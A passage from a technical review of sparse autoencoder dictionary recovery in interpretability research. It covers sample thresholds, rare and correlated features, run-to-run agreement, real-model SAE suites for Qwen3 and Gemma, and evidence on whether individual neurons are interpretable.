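An SAE could still need more data than other methods. Choi and colleagues kept the number of samples fixed as the dictionary grew, so the number of samples per atom fell from 326 to 81. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of dictionary size from that of fewer samples per atom. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the size of the training set, and the gap between SAEs and per-sample inference persisted.

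Too little training is another possible explanation. In the dictionary of 12,288 atoms, each atom is active in only 0.5 per cent of samples, so a batch of 128 samples usually contains a given atom once or not at all. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this problem in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. A network with as many dimensions as features should give each feature its own direction. But when features were active only 1 per cent of the time, 82 per cent of them appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. Choi and colleagues trained their SAEs for five passes over a million samples, which makes this explanation less likely in their case but does not exclude it.

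### When some atoms are rare

In real data, some features are far more common than others. Choi and colleagues imitated this by making the frequency of the atom with rank r proportional to r^(−β), while keeping the average number of active atoms near 60. All atoms are equally common at β = 0, while at β = 1 the most common few are active in every sample and the rarest of the 12,288 atoms is active in about 490 of the million samples.

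| Atoms | Method | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | ReLU SAE | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 3,072 | TopK SAE | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 3,072 | Per-sample sparse coding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 12,288 | ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 12,288 | TopK SAE | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 12,288 | Per-sample sparse coding | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

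Unequal atom frequencies make recovery harder for the smaller dictionary but double the TopK SAE's score for the larger one, probably because the SAE can learn the common atoms even when it cannot learn the whole dictionary. The ReLU SAE does worst at β = 1. Its reconstructions there are less accurate than predicting the average sample, so the problem in its training is more basic than learning the wrong atoms.

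The counting argument also gives a minimum number of samples for each atom. If the other atoms are fully known, each sample containing the remaining atom provides M − k numbers towards determining its M entries. The atom must be active in at least M/(M − k) samples, which rounds up to two here. Even the rarest atom, with 490 samples, is far above this minimum. The high score of per-sample sparse coding confirms that the data are sufficient.

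In other experiments, rare atoms can have too few examples. Korznikov and colleagues drew each atom's frequency from a range of 6.3 per cent down to about one in 316,000. An atom at the bottom of that range would be active only about three times in a million samples.

### Why the results disagree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, used synthetic data to test whether agreement between training runs is a good substitute for comparison with the true dictionary, and concluded that it is. Choi and colleagues cite these experiments as an example of successful recovery. Song, Muhamed and colleagues also proved, in Wang and colleagues' summary, that if a TopK SAE has exactly the right sparsity and zero reconstruction error, its features are unique up to order and scale. This guarantee is limited in practice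 because, by the amortisation theorem, a one-pass encoder cannot compute exact codes for an overcomplete dictionary.

Other experiments differ widely in size and sparsity. In all the settings below, atoms are active independently or nearly so.

| Study | Dimensions | Atoms | Mean active atoms | Atom frequencies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 3,072 | 60 | Equal | TopK scores 0.98 |
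| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 12,288 | 60 | Equal | TopK scores 0.18 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | Equal | TopK recovers 99.9 per cent of atoms, three other SAEs almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | Very unequal | TopK recovers 43 per cent, the others 7 to 9 per cent |
| Wang and colleagues | 80 | 100 | 5 | Unequal | An ordinary SAE scores 0.48, an ordered one 0.81 |

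Dictionary size alone cannot explain these results. TopK recovered nearly all of the dictionary used by Korznikov and colleagues, which has 32 atoms per dimension, twice the highest ratio in the experiments of Choi and colleagues. The dictionary's codes are also harder to compute. By the L1 condition for non-negative coefficients, a random dictionary with 3,200 atoms and 20 active needs about 117 dimensions, but this one has only 100, so L1 minimisation could not recover all the codes exactly even given the true atoms. An SAE can evidently find atoms without being able to compute exact codes.

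Korznikov and colleagues attribute the success of TopK to its hard limit on the number of active latents, which allows fewer alternative solutions. But Choi and colleagues' TopK SAEs had the same kind of limit and failed at 12,288 atoms.

A better explanation may be how easily learning starts. In the setting of Korznikov and colleagues, the latent nearest to a given atom in a random initial dictionary has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.35, and the interference from other active atoms has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the signal is about 0.8 times the interference. In both settings of Choi and colleagues in the table, this ratio is only about 0.5. An atom's frequency also matters, because a latent can learn the atom only from samples that contain it. Each atom is active in 2 per cent of samples in the smaller dictionary of Choi and colleagues, and in about 0.5 per cent in the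 larger one. Of the three settings where all atoms are equally frequent, only the one where TopK fails has both a weak initial signal and rare atoms. Three cases are too few to establish this explanation, but an experiment that varied the number of active atoms and their frequency separately could test it.

Wang and colleagues show how much unequal frequencies can hurt even in a small, barely overcomplete dictionary. They trained on 100,000 samples, far more than the counting bound of about 107 or N²/M, which is 125. Their ordered SAE reconstructs each sample from only its first few latents, with the number chosen at random, so the first latents have to represent the most useful atoms. Training freezes the latents one at a time, starting with the first, which resembles decimation. The ordered SAE had less than a third of the ordinary SAE's reconstruction error. This surprised Wang and colleagues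 because the ordering restricts the solutions the SAE can reach.

### Correlated and nested atoms

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which features are correlated. With 100 active latents, TopK had an average nearest-atom similarity of 0.825, compared with 0.499 for the next best SAE. With 20 active latents, TopK's similarity fell to 0.644. All four SAEs explained at least 77 per cent of the variance, even when the similarity was as low as 0.31.

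*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* studies nested features, where one feature tends to occur only when another does. An L1 penalty should favour merging such features into one atom. The paper reports 200 training runs across ten combinations of nesting, sparsity penalty and dictionary size. None recovered the full dictionary at the required cosine similarity of 0.95, but none merged the features either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned atom was between 0.5 and 0.7. An atom that mixes two to four perpendicular features equally would have a similarity in this range. The learned codes also had about ten times as many active latents as the true codes.

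In the two-feature case, the solution that minimizes the exact sparse-coding objective is known to merge nested features. The paper therefore suggests that trained SAEs may not reach the minimum of their objective. If so, a proof that the minimum lies at the true dictionary, or at a merged one, does not predict what training will produce.

Too many active latents can have a similar effect without any nesting. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions, with about one feature active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. TopK recovered all 22 features with four active latents but only 11 per cent of them with 13, even though its reconstruction error was 34 times smaller with 13. A random dictionary of this size would also recover about 11 per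 cent of the features, because some of 128 random directions in eight dimensions would be close to a feature by chance.

### Agreement between runs as a substitute for the truth

Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic settings, agreement between runs correlated with true recovery at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. This supports Song and colleagues' conclusion.

The dictionary measure can mislead in individual cases. With 12,288 atoms and β = 1, two runs of MP-SAE had an average similarity of 0.60 to each other but 0.19 to the true dictionary. More than 2,000 of their atoms were near-duplicates. The two runs' codes were almost uncorrelated (0.05), so comparing codes would have revealed the problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary SAEs also resembled one another (0.57) more than they resembled the true dictionary (0.48).

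### Atoms that match a feature but never respond to it

A decoder column can point in the right direction even though its latent is never active when the feature is present. Bal checked for this by intervening on the toy network. He measured how the output changed when he removed each matched latent's contribution, and when he added it artificially. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were causally inert, meaning that they were never active when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE. The decoder columns of some inert latents had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with their matched features.

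One of the two causes Bal found is that toy networks often store two features in opposite directions. A score that ignores sign matches one latent to both features, but the latent's activation cannot be negative, so it responds to only one of them. Removing the latent has no effect on the other feature, but adding it with a negative sign steers the network towards that feature. The latent can therefore be used to control the other feature but not to monitor it. Bal observed this pattern in five opposite pairs. Better training does not remove the pattern, but a score that respects sign would not match the latent to the other feature.

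The other cause is competition under the TopK rule. A latent may point along the right atom but be kept out of the top k by other latents whenever the atom is active. This happens mainly in poorly trained SAEs. Respecting the sign does not detect it, but the code score does, because a latent that stays inactive when its atom is present cannot correlate positively with it.

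## Applying the thresholds to the activations of real networks

For a real model, M is the number of dimensions in the layer, and P is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the SAE's training text. Nobody knows N and k, so a natural first guess is the SAE's own settings.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models. For the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 atoms with 80 or 160 active, on about 9 billion tokens of educational web text. The model's layers have 2,048 dimensions, a figure given in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes another set of SAEs for the same family. With 65,536 atoms and 80 active,

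α = 0.031, ρ = 0.0012 and γ ≈ 137,000.

The table compares these SAEs with two from an older suite for Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained that suite, *Gemma Scope*, on 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE, and its model card lists the token count for each dictionary size. All rows assume 80 active atoms.

| Model | Atoms | Training tokens | Counting bound | N²/M | Tokens relative to N²/M |
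|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16,384 | 9 billion | 17,000 | 131,000 | 69,000 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65,536 | 9 billion | 68,000 | 2.1 million | 4,300 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 4 billion | 17,000 | 117,000 | 34,000 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 1.1 million | 477 million | 34 times |

All four SAEs had far more data than either formula requires. N²/M is only approximate, but it would have to be thousands of times too low for the Qwen3 SAEs to have had too little data. White noise multiplies the number of samples message passing needs by (1 + r)², where r is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, but r would have to be about 64 before the larger Qwen3 dictionary had too few.

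But the margin shrinks quickly as dictionaries grow. In the Gemma suite, a 64-fold increase in atoms came with only a fourfold increase in tokens, which cut the margin by a factor of about a thousand. The formulas also depend on the number of true atoms, which may be much larger than the number of latents. For Qwen3-1.7B, 9 billion tokens exceed N²/M as long as there are fewer than about 4.3 million true atoms (√(PM)).

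### A feature that appears once in ten million tokens

These figures treat all atoms as equally common. An average atom in the larger Qwen3 dictionary is active once in about 800 tokens, but some features must be much rarer, such as one for a little-known village. A feature active once in ten million tokens would occur about 900 times in the training text.

Two occurrences of this feature are enough, by the counting argument, if all the other atoms are known. It takes about 20 million tokens to see two occurrences, so the data contain plenty of information about the feature.

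Learning it from scratch is much harder. If an atom is active in a fraction p of samples, one pass through the overlap equations multiplies a tiny overlap with it by PMp²/k². The overlap grows only if

P > k²/(Mp²).

When p = k/N, this equals the usual N²/M. When p = 1/10,000,000, with 80 active atoms in 2,048 dimensions, it is about 310 trillion tokens, or 35,000 times the number used.

Learning the common atoms first lowers the threshold, because they no longer act as noise. If they leave a fraction f of the variance unexplained, the threshold is multiplied by f². It is still about 3 trillion tokens when f is 0.1, and falls to 9 billion only when f is about 0.005. With 9 billion tokens, message passing could start to learn features that occur at least once in 54,000 tokens, or once in 540,000 when f is 0.1. Tripling a feature's coefficient also lowers the threshold by a factor of 81.

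This is a very wide hard phase. With f = 0.1, the remaining interference along any direction has a standard deviation of about 0.06 if it is spread evenly. A coefficient of 1 along the rare atom is therefore 16 standard deviations, so anyone who knew the direction could pick out all 900 occurrences, but finding the direction is difficult. The threshold applies to message passing in an approximate theory, and a method that looked for rare, large values might need less data.

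SAE training also gives such a feature little weight. With 80 features of similar size active per token, representing it perfectly reduces the total squared error by about one part in a billion. He, Wang and colleagues trained in batches of 20,480 tokens, so the feature appears in about one batch in 490. Tokens from the same document are also not independent samples. If each article mentions the village ten times, 900 occurrences come from only 90 articles.

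Feature frequencies in real networks are very unequal. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most latents in its SAEs for Gemma 3 are rarely active and that the frequencies have a long tail. The rarest features may not be in the activations at all, in which case no amount of data can recover them. Guo and colleagues found that unequal frequencies raise the width a toy network needs to represent every feature, and that narrower networks are most likely to leave out the rarest ones.

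### Correlated features and learned directions

The planted model assumes that features occur independently. Suppose instead that feature b almost always occurs with feature a. If coefficients can have either sign, the dictionaries {a, b} and {a, a + b} both code the joint samples with two atoms. The first dictionary is sparser only on samples with b alone, which it codes with one atom instead of two. If b occurs once in ten million tokens and is alone in 1 per cent of those cases, 9 billion tokens contain about nine such samples. If b implies a, as "poodle" implies "dog", there are none, and no amount of data can distinguish the two dictionaries by sparsity alone.

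Correlations usually raise the number of samples needed, although an estimator given them in advance could use them as extra evidence. Standard SAEs are not given them. On the outputs of Qwen3's attention layers, He, Wang and colleagues found that the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less reliably than the smaller one with the same number of active atoms. They suggest that the larger dictionary split stable features into less consistent pieces and worsened absorption, but they did not test this.

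The directions in real networks are not random either. Choi and colleagues found five atoms in the image model CLIP that respond to different aspects of beer, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. The atoms have cosine similarities of about 0.5 with one another and are often active on the same images. For random directions in CLIP's 768 dimensions, a similarity of 0.5 would be 14 standard deviations from zero.

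Similar atoms leave the counting bound unchanged, because any two different directions can be told apart when the data has no noise. But when six atoms with pairwise similarities of 0.5 are all active, noise causes 1.7 times as much variance in each fitted coefficient as it would if the atoms were perpendicular. The component they share is also active more often than any single atom, which should make the group easier to find. Similar atoms therefore probably make coarse concepts easier to learn and finer ones harder to separate.

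*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that trained SAEs also often contain pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions. A single atom could replace each pair if its coefficient could be positive or negative, but an SAE with a ReLU needs two latents. If the SAE learns them separately, each is active half as often as the single atom would be, and the number of samples required by the formula for rare features is four times as large.

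### An unknown number of features

The theory takes the number of features, N, as given, but this number may have no definite value in a language model. Choi and colleagues trained their per-sample method on CLIP with dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 atoms. A single atom for golden retrievers in the smaller dictionary corresponded to six in the larger one, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs learned nearly the same retriever atom at both sizes. A dog and its parts are both real features, so it's not obvious which dictionary is right.

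If there is a fixed set of true atoms and the SAE has too few latents, the atoms it misses act as structured noise, and some latents may mix several atoms. One open problem McDougall and colleagues list is measuring how much SAEs miss that wider SAEs capture. If features can be subdivided without end, N²/M grows without bound, so a sample threshold makes sense only for a stated level of detail.

### Dense and curved structure

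White noise averages out as samples accumulate, but other structure in the activations does not. Some activations have huge norms, especially at the first token of a text, and the Qwen team removed these before training. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty that eliminated all latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Such steps bring the data or the learned codes closer to the planted model. Frequent directions are easy to find, so they should not raise the threshold for the other atoms much if the SAE can represent them. But if the network uses a dense direction, a penalty on frequent latents may force the SAE to split it across several latents.

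Curved structure is a bigger problem. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle. An SAE that uses one atom at a time can approximate the circle with n evenly spaced atoms, with a squared error of at most sin²(π/n), or about 10 per cent for ten atoms and 0.1 per cent for a hundred. But if all times of year are equally common, rotating all the atoms together leaves the average error unchanged. More samples give a more accurate estimate of the circle but no reason to prefer one set of atoms over another, so there is no threshold beyond which the atoms become identifiable.

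*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches, but its theorem does not guarantee that different runs will agree on the uniform circle, which many different sets of patches fit equally well.

### Very sparse codes

The planted theory assumes that a constant fraction of atoms is active, and in the larger Qwen3 dictionary that fraction is about 0.1 per cent. This has little effect on the sample thresholds, because the counting bound per atom depends only on k/M, and N²/M does not depend on k.

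Codes with 80 active atoms are very sparse relative to 65,536 atoms, but much less sparse relative to 2,048 dimensions. A single thresholding pass over a random dictionary of this size can reliably handle only about 23 active atoms. L1 minimisation can handle many more, and would need only about 1,140 dimensions even for 160 active atoms if the coefficients are non-negative. The clustering algorithms with guarantees do not reach this range, because with 80 active atoms the noise in the inner product of two samples is about 1.8, more than a typical shared atom contributes.

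### Whether training runs agree

When the true dictionary is unknown, the main indirect evidence of recovery is agreement between runs. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Over 36 settings, their per-sample method averaged 0.84 for agreement between dictionaries and 0.78 for codes, compared with about 0.71 and 0.57 for six kinds of SAE.

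The Pythia experiment with 12,288 atoms used 500 million tokens, about 2,500 times N²/M. The synthetic test with the same number of atoms used a million samples, only five times N²/M. Yet the method recovered the synthetic dictionary with a score of at least 0.92, while two runs on Pythia agreed at only 0.81. The Pythia experiment used 500 times as much data, so the average number of samples per atom cannot explain its lower score.

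Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations contain more concepts, with more unequal frequencies, and may not be sparse sums of directions. Rare features could account for part of the shortfall. With about 110 active atoms in 768 dimensions, message passing could start to learn a feature only if it occurs at least once in 5,600 tokens. After the dictionary explains 93 per cent of the variance, as it did for Pythia, this threshold would fall to once in 80,000 tokens.

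Runs agree more on coarse structure. Choi and colleagues grouped the CLIP atoms into clusters and compared the cluster centres between runs. They scaled the score so that 1 means as much agreement as between repeated clusterings of the same dictionary. Their method scored 1 for clusters of about 192 atoms, 0.94 for clusters of 12 and 0.88 for clusters of three. This would be expected if a concept's general direction is well defined but its division into atoms is less so.

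Stopping training too early also causes dictionaries from different runs to disagree. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when dictionaries from different runs were no more alike than random ones. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73, or 2.4 times the chance level. Stopping when the error levelled off would have produced an SAE with good reconstruction but arbitrary atoms.

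Those extra epochs added computation but no new data, so the SAE had needed more training rather than more samples. Liu also found that agreement can be misleading during training. Resetting dead latents raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below the level reached without resetting.

On Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance for every dictionary size tested, given enough training. The dictionaries had at most about 10,000 atoms in 1,024 dimensions. Chance similarity at that size is at most about 0.13, so the SAEs reached a similarity of at most about 0.6. Longer training improves agreement, but it did not bring real SAEs close to full agreement.

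### Are activations sparse sums of meaningful directions?

The results so far assume that a dictionary of sparse, meaningful directions exists. The original argument for looking for one was that single neurons are poor units of analysis. Bricken and colleagues pointed to neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

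Cammarata (2026) argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped find the circuit in InceptionV1 that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. On re-examination, nothing later in the network recovered the car feature from those neurons. Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's confusing late layers to its architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

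Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. The figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay's thesis as a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made more direct measurements in the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its neurons, which are grouped into "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were polysemantic. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell text that activates it from random text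 with 95 per cent accuracy.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to inputs that look unrelated, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" for both. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features of transcoders, SAE-like networks that imitate a layer's computation, are "neurons in disguise".

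The case for neurons has weak points. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Gemma 3, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Including the always-active expert in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied raises the share of neurons kept under their own rule from about 8 to 18 per cent. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that such findings depend on the prompts tested, which matters because a main purpose of interpretability is to explain behaviour on unexpected inputs.

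Neurons also have practical limits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the model's running state. The output of a layer of neurons is therefore exactly FX, where the atoms of F are the neurons' output vectors and are known from the model's weights. If these atoms are the right units, nobody has to estimate a dictionary for that layer, so the number of samples needed to estimate one is irrelevant.

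Sampling activations would be a poor way to find this dictionary anyway. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, each with 21,504 neurons writing into 5,376 dimensions. It needs about 4,600 active neurons per layer, so k/M is 0.86, and the counting bound rises to about seven samples per atom. By the last layer, the residual stream contains contributions from all 286,000 active neurons but still has only 5,376 dimensions, so no method could recover the neurons' separate activations from the residual stream alone.

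An SAE with 100 active latents on the residual stream therefore cannot work by recovering individual neurons. It can succeed only if many neurons act together, so that their combined output has a much sparser description than the list of neurons. The studies of individual neurons don't rule this out, but they also don't show that the combined directions are fixed or unique, which the recovery thresholds assume.
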